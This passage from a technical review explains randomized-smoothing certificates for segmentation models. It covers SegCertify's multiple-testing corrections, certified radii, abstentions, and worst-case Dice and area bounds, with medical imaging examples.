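| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

When 90% of the copies agree, 1,000 copies are enough to certify most of the radius of 0.64 that the theorem would allow if pA were known to be 0.9. Large radii need many more copies. Even if every sampled copy gets the same label, a few in a million other copies might not, so the lower bound on pA cannot exceed α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, this limits the radius to about 3.8σ, however stable the model is.

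The guess and the count need separate samples because the bound is valid only for a class chosen before the counting starts. Suppose the base model labels exactly half of all noisy copies A and half B, so that nothing should be certified. If the class is fixed in advance, the chance that its bound exceeds one half is at most 0.001. If the procedure counted first and then picked the class with the higher count, an unusually high count for either class would produce a false certificate, which roughly doubles the chance. Fischer and colleagues keep two sets of samples for the same reason. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because a class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half and the procedure will almost always abstain.

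*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) instead calculates bounds for all the classes at once and divides α among them, so that the bounds hold jointly whichever class ranks first. The individual bounds are slightly looser, but this method also bounds pB directly, so the full formula can be used.

The failure probability α is the maximum chance, for any given image, that unlucky noise draws lead the procedure to issue a false certificate. A valid certificate holds for every perturbation within the radius, so α is not the chance that an attack will succeed. Someone who certifies 1,000 images at α = 0.001 should expect at most one false certificate on average. When the sample is large, choosing a much smaller α barely shrinks the radius. With 90% agreement among 100,000 copies, lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius by less than 0.01. This is useful for segmentation, where every pixel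 needs its own test.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, warns against drawing more copies and testing again at the same α when the procedure abstains, because each attempt is another chance for a false certificate. Voráček instead uses a sequence of bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size, so the user can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

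Because the vote is sampled, an attacker could also make the model abstain without changing the winning label. The certificate guarantees that A would still win a vote over all possible noise, but a hospital that receives the perturbed image can only run the model on a finite number of noisy copies. Near the edge of the radius, A's share of the vote may be barely above one half, and the model may abstain because the sample is too small to identify the winner.

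Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Producing a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the model abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run, then subtracts a safety margin set using other images. The failure probability is an average over images from the same source as those used to set the margin, so it may not hold for scans from a new machine. The original procedure doesn't have this problem because it draws new noise samples for every image.

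### How much noise to add

For a fixed pA, the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) grows with the noise level σ, but more noise also hides detail that the base model needs, which lowers pA and leads to more wrong labels. The table shows the certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues obtained on ImageNet, which is the percentage of test images that received the correct label with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. At radius 0, it is the smoothed model's accuracy.

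| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 23 percentage points. The zeros appear because sampling cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for the lowest noise level and 1.91 for the middle one. They do not mean that attacks of that size would always succeed.

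Better base models have improved these figures, but the trade-off remains. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested models that first remove the noise with a diffusion model. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 74% at radius 0, 52% at radius 1 and 0% at radius 2. At σ = 1.0, it was 56%, 37% and 24% at the same radii.

They then let a second network choose the noise level for each image. The theorem still applies if the choice is the same for every perturbed image within the radius, which they ensure by smoothing the second network too. After further training of the classifier, the system reached 74%, 48% and 17%. It is a good compromise for someone who needs both small and large radii, but one of the fixed noise levels did better at each of the two larger radii.

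High-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise level, so a model that works at one resolution can work at double the resolution with twice the noise, which doubles the certified radius. But a perturbation that changes every pixel by the same amount also has twice the ℓ2 norm at double the resolution, so the larger radius doesn't cover a larger change of this kind. Averaging also blurs fine structures, and noise that leaves a lung's outline clear could hide a lesion a few pixels wide.

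### Training on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base model, but a model that handles noise badly will get small radii or none. An ordinary network is trained only on clean images. At σ = 0.5, practically every noisy copy of a 512 × 512 image is at a distance of about 256 from the original, so the network must label images unlike any in its training data. Its votes split among different labels, and the procedure abstains or certifies the wrong label.

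The usual remedy is to train the base model on correctly labelled images, with fresh Gaussian noise added at each training step. Cohen and colleagues show that this approximately maximises the probability that the model labels noisy copies correctly, which must be high for the certificate to hold. In their tests, certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched the noise used in the vote, and too little training noise seemed to reduce accuracy more than too much.

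In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) confirm that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise training, both on ImageNet and on small photographs. They also note that noise training takes longer and often lowers accuracy on clean images. A developer who wants several noise levels may need a separate model for each. A hospital that has bought a finished product may be unable to retrain it, which is one reason to consider removing the noise before the image reaches the network.

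## Extending the certificate to every pixel

Segmentation is classification repeated at every pixel, so the single-label theorem covers it in principle. But a 512 × 512 mask has 262,144 labels, some of them close to a tie, and the user wants one guarantee for the whole mask. Fischer and colleagues worked out why the obvious approaches fail at this scale and designed a method, SegCertify, that avoids those failures. It is still the usual baseline, most recently in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026).

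### Why the direct routes fail

One option is to treat the whole mask as a single label. Two masks that differ in one pixel then count as different classes, and the theorem requires one exact mask to get more than half of the votes. Suppose noise changes each pixel's label independently with probability 1 in 10,000. Each noisy copy will then have about 26 changed pixels, and the chance of getting the usual mask in full is about 4 in a trillion. The chance is higher for real masks because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, but if even one pixel flips half the time, no mask can get a majority.

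The other option is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius. All the pixels can share the same noisy copies, so each pixel doesn't need its own set. But if one pixel has a tiny radius, so does the mask, and if one pixel abstains, the mask has no certificate. Real masks nearly always contain such a pixel. Where the lung meets the heart, the two classes split the vote, and no number of copies can certify a pixel whose top class has half the votes or fewer.

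The second route also accumulates errors. Each pixel's certificate has a chance α of being false, so the chance of at least one false certificate in a mask of N pixels is at most N × α. For a 512 × 512 mask and α = 0.001, that bound is 262, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Using α/N for each pixel restores the guarantee but requires more noisy copies of the image. If a pixel's top class gets 51% of the votes, an ordinary test at α = 0.001 needs about 24,000 copies for a 50% chance of certifying it. At α/N it needs about 83,000, and each copy requires a full run of the segmentation network. Massena and colleagues reject this approach for the same reason.

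Fischer and colleagues demonstrated both failures on an artificial problem with 100 pixels and two classes. The simulated model mislabelled each of 99 pixels with probability γ and the remaining one with probability 5γ. Treating the mask as one label failed almost as soon as γ rose above zero. Certifying each pixel separately worked at higher values of γ, but failed for the whole mask once the method could no longer show that the less reliable pixel had a majority class.

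### SegCertify step by step

SegCertify gives up on the unstable pixels and certifies the rest. The user chooses a vote threshold τ, at least one half and below 1, and the smoothed model labels a pixel only if its top class clears that threshold:

gᵢ(x) = c if P(fᵢ(x + ε) = c) > τ for some class c, and ∅ otherwise

Here fᵢ(x + ε) is the label that the base model gives pixel i in a noisy copy of the image, and ∅ is an abstention. Every pixel that receives a label has the same certified radius,

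R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

which is the single-label formula with τ in place of pA. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

As in the single-label case, the algorithm estimates the vote shares by sampling:

1. Segment n₀ noisy copies of the image and take each pixel's most common label as its candidate.
2. Segment n fresh noisy copies and count how many give each pixel its candidate label.
3. For each pixel, calculate a p-value, the probability of getting at least that many votes if the candidate's true share were exactly τ. This is a binomial test, the same calculation as for a biased coin.
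4. Apply a correction that limits the chance of any false certificate in the whole mask to α.
5. Output the candidate label for each pixel that passes, ∅ for the others, and the common radius R.

A pixel that gets every vote could support a much larger radius than one that barely exceeds τ, but SegCertify gives both the same radius. In exchange, the user gets one radius for the whole mask, and each test only has to check whether a pixel's vote share exceeds τ. Most pixels in the middle of an organ have vote shares far above τ, so their p-values are extremely small and remain significant even after a severe correction for multiple testing.

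### Correcting for a quarter of a million tests

The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, certifies a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N. The probability of an error at any of the N pixels is then at most α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the events are dependent, as errors at different pixels may be because the pixels share their noisy copies.

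Holm's correction is less strict and equally safe. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1), the third with α/(N − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and abstains on that pixel and all the remaining ones. To see why this is safe, suppose m pixels have a true share of τ or less, so certifying any of them would be an error. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m pixels are still untested, so the limit is at most α/m. The chance that any of the m pixels has a p-value that small is at most m × α/m = α.

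For a 512 × 512 mask with α = 0.001, Bonferroni's per-pixel p-value limit is 0.001/262,144, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁹. The table shows the effect of this limit with n = 100 and τ = 0.75. The last column gives the share of the mask's pixels that must pass before Holm's correction accepts a pixel with that many votes.

| Agreeing votes out of 100 | p-value | Passes Bonferroni | Passes Holm once |
|---|---|---|---|
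| 97 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | yes | always |
| 96 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | no | 78% have passed |
| 95 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | no | 97% have passed |
| 94 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | no | 99.4% have passed |

Under Bonferroni, proving that a share exceeds 75% takes 97 agreeing votes out of 100. Under Holm, it takes 96 once 95% of the pixels have passed. For a pixel tested alone, 89 would be enough.

This gap between the threshold and the number of votes needed to prove that a pixel exceeds it causes many avoidable abstentions. A pixel with a true share of 90% is well above τ, but it gets 97 or more votes out of 100 less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 copies, it would need only about 83% of the votes and would almost always pass. In the artificial problem, SegCertify also certified fewer pixels as γ rose because correct candidates got too few votes in the second round of sampling, although Fischer and colleagues mainly blame wrong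 candidates from the first. With 100 copies, a label that is right 90% of the time is practically certain to be the candidate, but it reaches the 93 votes required there only about a fifth of the time. Their remedy of using 1,000 copies in both rounds fixed the problem.

The number of copies also limits τ, and with it the radius. The best result a pixel can achieve is n votes out of n, for which the p-value is τⁿ. If that exceeds α/N, no pixel passes, and Holm's correction is no help because its first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's. The highest usable threshold is therefore

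τ = (α/N)^(1/n)

For a 512 × 512 mask and 100 copies, this is 0.82. The radius then cannot exceed 0.93σ, or 0.23 at σ = 0.25, however stable the model is. Larger radii at the same noise level need more copies:

| Vote threshold τ | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Fewest copies that can certify any pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67σ | 0.17 | 68 |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 0.32 | 184 |
| 0.95 | 1.64σ | 0.41 | 378 |
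| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.58 | 1,929 |

At these minimums, a pixel needs a unanimous vote to be certified. Fischer and colleagues reached the limit in tests on photographs of about two million pixels. With 300 copies, certified accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly. The formula gives a limit of τ = 0.93 for those images.

A user who can tolerate a few false certificates can relax the correction. For example, the guarantee could be that, with probability 99.9%, at most 262 of the mask's pixels (0.1%) have false certificates. Even the simplest such correction would cut the requirement from 97 votes to 94. In simulations with a million pixels, allowing one error greatly increased the number of pixels certified. This is risky for medical images, because 262 pixels would fill a 16 × 16 square and the errors could all fall on one small lesion.

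### Which changes an attacker can still force

In Theorem 5.1, Fischer and colleagues state that a labelled pixel satisfies gᵢ(x + δ) = gᵢ(x) for every perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R. This is stronger than their proof supports. The proof applies the single-label theorem, which guarantees that the class with the most votes stays the same. The smoothed model here also requires that class's share of the votes to exceed τ, and the proof does not show that it still does after an attack.

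Consider a pixel whose class A has a share pA above τ. As in the single-label case, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can reduce that share to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

At the edge of the radius, ‖δ‖/σ equals Φ⁻¹(τ). Since pA is above τ, the lower bound on A's probability, Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), is above Φ(0) = ½. So A keeps more than half of the votes and no other class can overtake it. But its share may well fall below τ, in which case the model abstains at that pixel. Therefore gᵢ(x + δ) is either gᵢ(x) or ∅.

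The weaker statement cannot be improved without further assumptions. Take σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and a base model with a flat decision boundary, which is the worst case for the single-label theorem, and suppose that A has 80% of the vote. The certified radius is 0.17, but a perturbation of size 0.042 towards the boundary lowers A's share to 75%, and any larger one makes the model abstain. At the full radius, the share would be 57%. For A to stay above 75% throughout the radius, its share in the original image would have to be above 91%.

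The error does not affect the published accuracy figures, which describe unperturbed images. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) repeats the incorrect equality unchanged and uses SegCertify to certify maps of the pixels that most influenced a classifier.

The guarantee also applies in reverse, from a perturbed image to the original. This is useful to a hospital, which sees only the image it receives. If the smoothed model gives a pixel of the received image the label A with a share above τ, and the original image lies within distance R, then A must have more than half of the votes in the original too. Every label that the model outputs is therefore the winning label for the original image, apart from the chance α of a sampling error, even at pixels where the model would have abstained originally. An attacker who stays within the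 radius can blank out parts of the mask or fill blanks with the original winner, but cannot replace one label with another.

This protection depends on the software leaving the blank pixels unlabeled. If it fills them with the most common label in the vote to give the doctor a complete mask, the attacker may have changed some of those labels. The most common label is secure for pixels that would have been certified in the original image, but the hospital does not have that image and cannot tell which pixels those are.

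Sampling makes blanking even easier, as it does for a single label. With 100 copies of a perturbed 512 × 512 image, a pixel again needs about 97 agreeing votes. A pixel with a true share of 99% gets enough votes 98% of the time. A perturbation at the edge of the radius could lower that share to 95% at worst, and the pixel would then pass only 27% of the time, though more copies would help.

An attack that only causes abstentions can still do harm. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) points out that a system that abstains needs a fallback, and that an attacker can trigger it so often that it has to handle the full workload. The paper's attacks tamper with the model during training instead of perturbing a scan, but the consequence is the same. In radiotherapy, the fallback would be a clinician outlining the organs by hand, which is acceptable for one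 patient but not for every patient on a busy day.

### First results, on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, a set of traffic photographs with 19 labelled classes. Each image has 1024 × 2048 pixels, eight times as many as a 512 × 512 X-ray, which raises the Bonferroni requirement to 98 votes out of 100. They trained the base model, HRNetV2, with noise of σ = 0.25. The table gives the results for n₀ = 10, n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. At scales below 1, the network segments a shrunken copy of the noisy image and the mask is enlarged afterwards, so the radius still refers to the full-size image. Mean IoU is averaged over classes and images.

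| Scale | σ | Radius | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 84% | 0.43 | 7% | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 82% | 0.43 | 13% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% | 0.43 | 20% | 93 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |

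An ordinary HRNetV2 at full scale, trained without noise and with no certificate, had an accuracy of 97% and a mean IoU of 0.81. Most of the smoothed model's drop in performance comes from training with noise, since the noise-trained network scored only 91% and 0.57 when run once on clean images. Smoothing at σ = 0.25 lowered accuracy by another 3 percentage points but slightly raised the mean IoU, because the smoothed model tended to abstain where it would have been wrong.

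At full scale, the results get much worse once the noise is stronger than in training. At σ = 0.50, twice the training level, the model labels only a third of the pixels correctly, abstains on 40%, and certifies a wrong label for the remaining quarter or so. Halving the image size prevents this because it also brings the noise back to roughly the training level, but it loses fine detail.

The abstention rate can hide a collapse of this kind. Niazi and colleagues ran SegCertify on photographs of faces with a network trained without noise. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 cut abstentions from 40% of pixels to 9%, but the mean IoU also fell, from 0.05 to 0.02. The noise was so strong that the network gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so SegCertify abstained less often.

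Their own method avoids the collapse by adding noise only in the directions in which an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the dataset differ from one another. It kept a mean IoU of 0.57 at σ = 0.5. However, the certificate covers only combinations of those differences, such as a wider smile or darker hair, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who changes the pixels in some other pattern.

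Abstentions are more common near the boundaries between classes. In a later test of SegCertify on Cityscapes, the model abstained on 19% of pixels near a boundary and 5% of the others. The interior of a large organ should therefore be fairly easy to certify, while a thin structure such as a clavicle may be harder because most of its pixels may be near a boundary. Abstentions near boundaries also matter for radiotherapy, because planners need to know where the boundary is.

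Using 500 copies, τ = 0.95, σ = 0.50 and half-size images raises the radius to 0.82, but accuracy is then 82%, mean IoU is 0.49, 16% of pixels are abstentions, and each image takes 229 seconds. Performance also drops more on harder images. On Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 classes, SegCertify's accuracy at full scale was 55% at a radius of 0.17, compared with 77% for an ordinary network, and it abstained on 22% of the pixels.

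A single run of the network on a Cityscapes image takes about half a second, so certifying at one scale takes well over a hundred times as long. Combining the predictions from several scales took 1,041 seconds per image and did not raise the accuracy above 88%. These times are for an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. About 30 seconds per image were spent calculating p-values, which could be avoided with a short precomputed table, since 100 copies give only 101 possible vote counts. The remaining time is mostly spent running the network. SegCertify has no faster mode for everyday use, because producing the mask requires the same kind of test as certifying it.

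### Certifying a coarser label

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) reduces abstentions by allowing pixels to have broader labels. Its algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, uses a hierarchy of classes in which "car" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle", and selects a level for each pixel. If a pixel's votes are split between "car" and "truck", for example, they all support "vehicle", so the algorithm can use that label instead of abstaining.

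AdaptiveCertify has to fix each pixel's level before counting the votes, for the same reason that SegCertify picks its candidates from a separate sample. It averages the base model's class probabilities over the first n₀ copies and chooses a coarser level when the gap between the top two classes is smaller. It then draws n fresh copies, converts each pixel's labels to the chosen level and tests the count against τ with Bonferroni's correction. At a coarser level, votes for "car" and "truck" can both count towards "vehicle". Merging classes leaves the radius unchanged and can only add votes, so given the same noisy copies, AdaptiveCertify never abstains more often than SegCertify with the same correction.

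A coarse label is less informative than an exact one, and a model that labelled every pixel "object" would never abstain. Anani and colleagues therefore measure certified information gain, in which a correct label covering m of the K classes scores 1 − log m / log K. An exact label scores 1, and one covering 4 of 19 classes scores 0.53. The table compares the two methods on 200 images from each dataset, with σ = 0.25, n = 100 and τ = 0.75.

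| Dataset | Classes | Abstentions, SegCertify | Abstentions, AdaptiveCertify | Information gain, SegCertify | Information gain, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

AdaptiveCertify removes between a fifth and a third of the abstentions, but it adds little information because the labels it recovers are vague. It helps most where many classes are similar. Near boundaries in Cityscapes, abstentions fell from 19% to 14%.

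The ACDC dataset in this table contains driving scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, and is different from the heart-scan dataset with the same abbreviation. Anani and colleagues segmented it with a network trained only on Cityscapes, and SegCertify abstained three times as often as it did on Cityscapes. Scans from an unfamiliar machine might also raise the abstention rate, but these tests didn't measure that.

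None of the four datasets is medical, and AdaptiveCertify would add little to many medical tasks. If the only classes are "polyp" and "background", the next level up covers everything, so the method reduces to SegCertify. Similarly, a label meaning "lung or background" is useless at the edge of a lung. The method would make more sense for a tumour divided into several zones. If the predictions for a pixel were split between two zones, it could still be certified as tumour, which may be all that a surgeon or radiotherapist needs to know at that point.

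### Varying the noise across the image

SegCertify checks each pixel against the perturbation that is worst for that pixel. But an attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image, and the change that does the most damage in one corner may do little in another. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this constraint to give a stronger guarantee.

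With equal noise everywhere, there is nothing to gain. The certificate for each pixel depends only on the total size of the perturbation, so the worst case for one pixel is the worst case for all of them. Localized smoothing divides the image into a grid and uses different noise for each cell's labels. To label the top left cell, it adds weak noise there and progressively stronger noise further away, on the assumption that a pixel's label depends mostly on its surroundings. A label with vote share p is then safe as long as

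Σ δd²/σd² < (Φ⁻¹(p))²

where the sum runs over all the pixels d of the image, δd is the change to pixel d and σd is the noise level there. Changes to distant cells, where σd is large, barely count.

Suppose an image has two cells, and labelling the pixels in one cell involves adding noise of 0.15 to that cell and 1.0 to the other. Suppose also that one pixel in each cell has a vote share of 97.7%, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is 2. The certificates show that overturning either label requires a perturbation of at least 0.30, concentrated in that pixel's own cell. Overturning both requires a perturbation of at least 0.42, divided between the cells. An attacker limited to 0.40 therefore cannot overturn both labels, although neither label is guaranteed individually.

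For a whole mask, Schuchardt and colleagues use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, to find how an attacker could best divide their effort. This gives a lower bound on the number of labels that stay unchanged, but doesn't identify which ones. A user can restrict the calculation to chosen pixels, such as those labelled tumour, to find the minimum number that will keep their label.

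The experiments used 100 everyday photographs from Pascal-VOC, a U-Net and a grid of 15 cells. Without the joint calculation, one of the models could not be certified beyond a radius of 0.45. With it, the limit rose to 1.15. In another comparison, SegCertify at σ = 0.1 had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24. Localized smoothing, with noise between 0.09 and 0.2, had a mean IoU about 6 percentage points higher and an average certified radius of 0.25.

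That comparison used 10,240 noisy copies per pixel for both methods. But localized smoothing needs separate copies for each of the 15 cells, so it segmented 153,600 images while SegCertify segmented 10,240. When SegCertify also segmented 153,600, most of the advantage disappeared, and localized smoothing was better only for some of the most accurate models. Solving the linear program takes about 2 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for the sampling on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

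On Cityscapes, with 24 cells and a different network, sampling took 20 minutes per image. With the same total number of copies, localized smoothing was better only among models with a mean IoU below 0.11, which are useless. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest that this network may use too much of the image for the method to work, or that training it with equal noise everywhere put it at a disadvantage.

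Localized smoothing, like AdaptiveCertify, was not tested on medical images in the paper that introduced it. The U-Net results are mildly encouraging, since most medical segmentation networks are U-Nets. Whether the gain would carry over depends on how much a network uses distant parts of the image to label a pixel. It can probably recognise the edge of a skin lesion from nearby pixels, but it may need information from much of the chest to find the boundary between the heart and other soft tissue.

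## From certified pixels to a guaranteed Dice score

SegCertify returns a list of certified pixels, but doctors use contours, areas and volumes, which depend on every pixel, including those where the model abstains. Abstentions affect contours most because most of them occur at the edges of structures. A guarantee about the whole mask therefore requires a rule for counting abstained pixels, and the choice of rule can greatly change the Dice score.

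### Three ways to count an abstention

Suppose a lesion covers 5,000 pixels of a 512 × 512 image, and SegCertify gives these results:

| | Certified as lesion | Certified as background | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion pixels | 3,900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Background pixels | 100 | 256,044 | 1,000 |

One rule is to exclude abstained pixels from both masks. The reference and the prediction then have 4,000 lesion pixels each and share 3,900, for a Dice score of 7,800/8,000 = 0.975. This score measures how good the certified labels are, but it rewards abstaining, since a model that certified one lesion pixel correctly and abstained everywhere else would score 1.

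Another rule is to treat abstained pixels as unlabelled. They then belong to no predicted region but stay in the reference, so the score is 7,800/(5,000 + 4,000) = 0.867. Abstaining on lesion pixels now lowers the score, but abstaining on background pixels does not, even though an attacker might be able to make the model label those as lesion.

The strictest rule, and the only one that gives a guaranteed score, lets the attacker choose the label of every abstained pixel. The attacker would label the 1,000 abstained lesion pixels as background and the 1,000 abstained background pixels as lesion, which lowers the Dice score to 7,800/10,000 = 0.78.

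The scores range from 0.975 to 0.78 although the model abstained on only 0.8% of the image. Certified pixel accuracy, which Niazi and colleagues use to report their segmentation results, would not reveal the problem, because it would be 99.2% even with every abstention counted as an error.

Fischer and colleagues compute the IoU for each class against the full reference mask and ignore only the abstention "class", so they treat abstained pixels as unlabelled. Laousy and colleagues write that their certified Dice score ignores the abstain class, which could mean either that they exclude abstained pixels from the calculation or that they treat them as unlabelled. The second is more likely, since they describe their score as an extension of Fischer and colleagues' work. Under either reading, a certified Dice score of 0.9 does not mean that the Dice score will stay above 0.9 under attack.

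Massena and colleagues count abstentions as errors when they compute certified pixel accuracy. This gives the worst case for accuracy, because an abstained pixel can at worst be wrong. But the Dice score also depends on the size of the predicted region, which an attacker can inflate with false lesion pixels.

### Deriving the worst case

Let P be the number of lesion pixels in the reference mask. If a predicted mask contains t of them, plus f background pixels, its Dice score is

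Dice = 2t / (P + t + f)

This score rises with t and falls with f, so the attacker wants t as small and f as large as possible. The certificate limits both. Let T be the number of lesion pixels certified correctly, F the number of background pixels certified as lesion, and A the number of abstained background pixels. The attacker cannot remove the T correct pixels, so t is at least T. Nor can the attacker add background pixels that are certified as background, so f is at most F + A. Putting these limits into the formula gives

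worst-case Dice = 2T / (P + T + F + A)

The corresponding IoU bound is T / (P + F + A), or 0.64 in the example. Both bounds hold for every perturbation within the certified radius, unless sampling produced a false certificate, which happens with probability α.

With several classes, the same calculation works for each class separately. For the clavicles, A is the number of abstained pixels outside the clavicles, and a pixel certified as heart can't become clavicle. Averaging the results over the classes gives a valid but pessimistic bound on the mean Dice score, because an abstained pixel can take only one wrong label at a time.

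The bound applies to a smoothed model that always outputs its top class. With SegCertify's own model at τ = 0.75, an attacker may still be able to blank certified pixels with less than about 91% of the vote. If all 3,900 correct lesion pixels were in that range, the Dice score with blanks unlabelled could fall to 0. Proving that a pixel's share exceeds 91% would take more than 200 noisy copies, even if they all agreed. The sensible course is to show the doctor the top-class mask and mark which parts are certified.

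Near the edge of the radius, a vote among only 100 copies could still pick the wrong class for a certified pixel. Reporting a slightly smaller radius and using more copies makes this error less likely.

The true worst case may be better than 0.78. To reach 0.78, a single perturbation would have to flip all 2,000 abstained pixels in the most harmful direction, and some may be hard to flip because they only narrowly missed certification. Without an attack, the top-class mask could score anywhere from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on how many abstained pixels it labels correctly.

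Reducing abstentions raises the worst-case Dice score far more than the Dice score that excludes abstained pixels. Suppose additional noisy copies let SegCertify certify half of the abstained pixels in each group, all correctly. The worst-case Dice score would rise from 0.78 to 0.88, while the score excluding abstentions would rise only from 0.975 to 0.978.

The same accounting works for other kinds of certificate. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) certifies pixels against patch attacks, which can change a small rectangle of the image in any way. It reports certified recall, T/P, rather than a certified IoU, because a bound on the IoU also requires an upper limit on false positives. When a method certifies background pixels too, F + A provides that limit.

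### Why small structures and edges suffer most

If the lesion in the example were round, it would be 80 pixels across, and the abstentions would fill a band about 4 pixels wide on each side of its edge. The width of such a band depends on the noise and the network more than on the size of the structure, so it takes up a larger share of a small structure than of a large one. For a disc of radius r, with abstentions up to w pixels from the edge on both sides and correct certified labels everywhere else,

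worst-case Dice = (r − w)² / (r² + w²)

The table shows the scores for w = 2. Excluding abstentions, every structure in it would score 1.

| Structure | Abstentions unlabelled | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Disc, 200 pixels across | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Disc, 40 pixels across | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Disc, 20 pixels across | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Disc, 10 pixels across | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Strip, 10 × 200 pixels | 0.74 | 0.58 |

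The worst-case Dice depends on shape as well as size. A disc with the same area as the strip would have a worst-case Dice of 0.84, because much less of it lies near an edge. Clavicles are shaped more like strips, and Laousy and colleagues observed that the abstained areas around them grew as the noise increased. A structure 4 pixels wide or less would have no certified pixels, so its worst-case Dice would be 0.

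Massena and colleagues measured a collapse of this kind on street scenes. Their network limits how fast its output can change with its input, so flipping each pixel's label requires a perturbation of at least a certain size. An attacker with a fixed limit on total perturbation can use it to remove correct pixels or add false ones. Their algorithm tries each way of dividing the perturbation between the two, always flipping the pixels that need the least first, and keeps the lowest IoU. For people, who take up little of each image, the IoU was 0.47 without an attack. The guaranteed value fell to 0.32 at a perturbation size of 0.01, 0.11 at 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.1. At 0.1, the paper also reports a guaranteed pixel accuracy of 82%. These are lower bounds, and a real attack might do much less damage, but the comparison shows that a high guaranteed pixel accuracy does not ensure a high guaranteed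 IoU for small objects.

### Bounds on area and on the missed part of a lesion

The area bound is simpler and needs no reference mask. Within the certified radius, the predicted lesion contains every pixel certified as lesion and may contain any of the abstained pixels. In the example, its area is therefore between 4,000 and 6,000 pixels. If the lesion stayed round, its diameter would be between 71 and 87 pixels, a difference of 22%. An attacker who shrank the lesion on one scan and enlarged it on the next might make its diameter appear to grow by more than 20%, which would count as progression under RECIST if the increase also exceeded 5 mm.

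In the worst case for Dice, the attacker removes 1,000 lesion pixels from the mask and adds 1,000 background pixels. The mask then covers 5,000 pixels, exactly the true area, so checking the lesion's size would not reveal the error.

Volumes are harder to bound than areas because a larger share of a solid object lies near its surface. With a two-pixel band of abstentions on each side of the edge, the measured area of a disc 40 pixels across could be anywhere from 19% too small to 21% too large. The volume of a ball of the same width could be anywhere from 27% too small to 33% too large. The worst-case Dice would be 0.80 for the disc and 0.71 for the ball.

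Certifying a 3D scan one slice at a time also weakens the guarantee. With 100 slices and α = 0.001 for each, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 10%. On the other hand, the certificate holds even if the attacker uses the full radius on every slice, so it covers some perturbations of the whole scan with an ℓ2 norm ten times the single-slice radius.

The missed share of a lesion is at most 1 − T/P, which is 22% in the example. At least 2% is missed whatever the attacker does, because 100 lesion pixels are certified as background. Massena and colleagues compute a similar bound for polyps.

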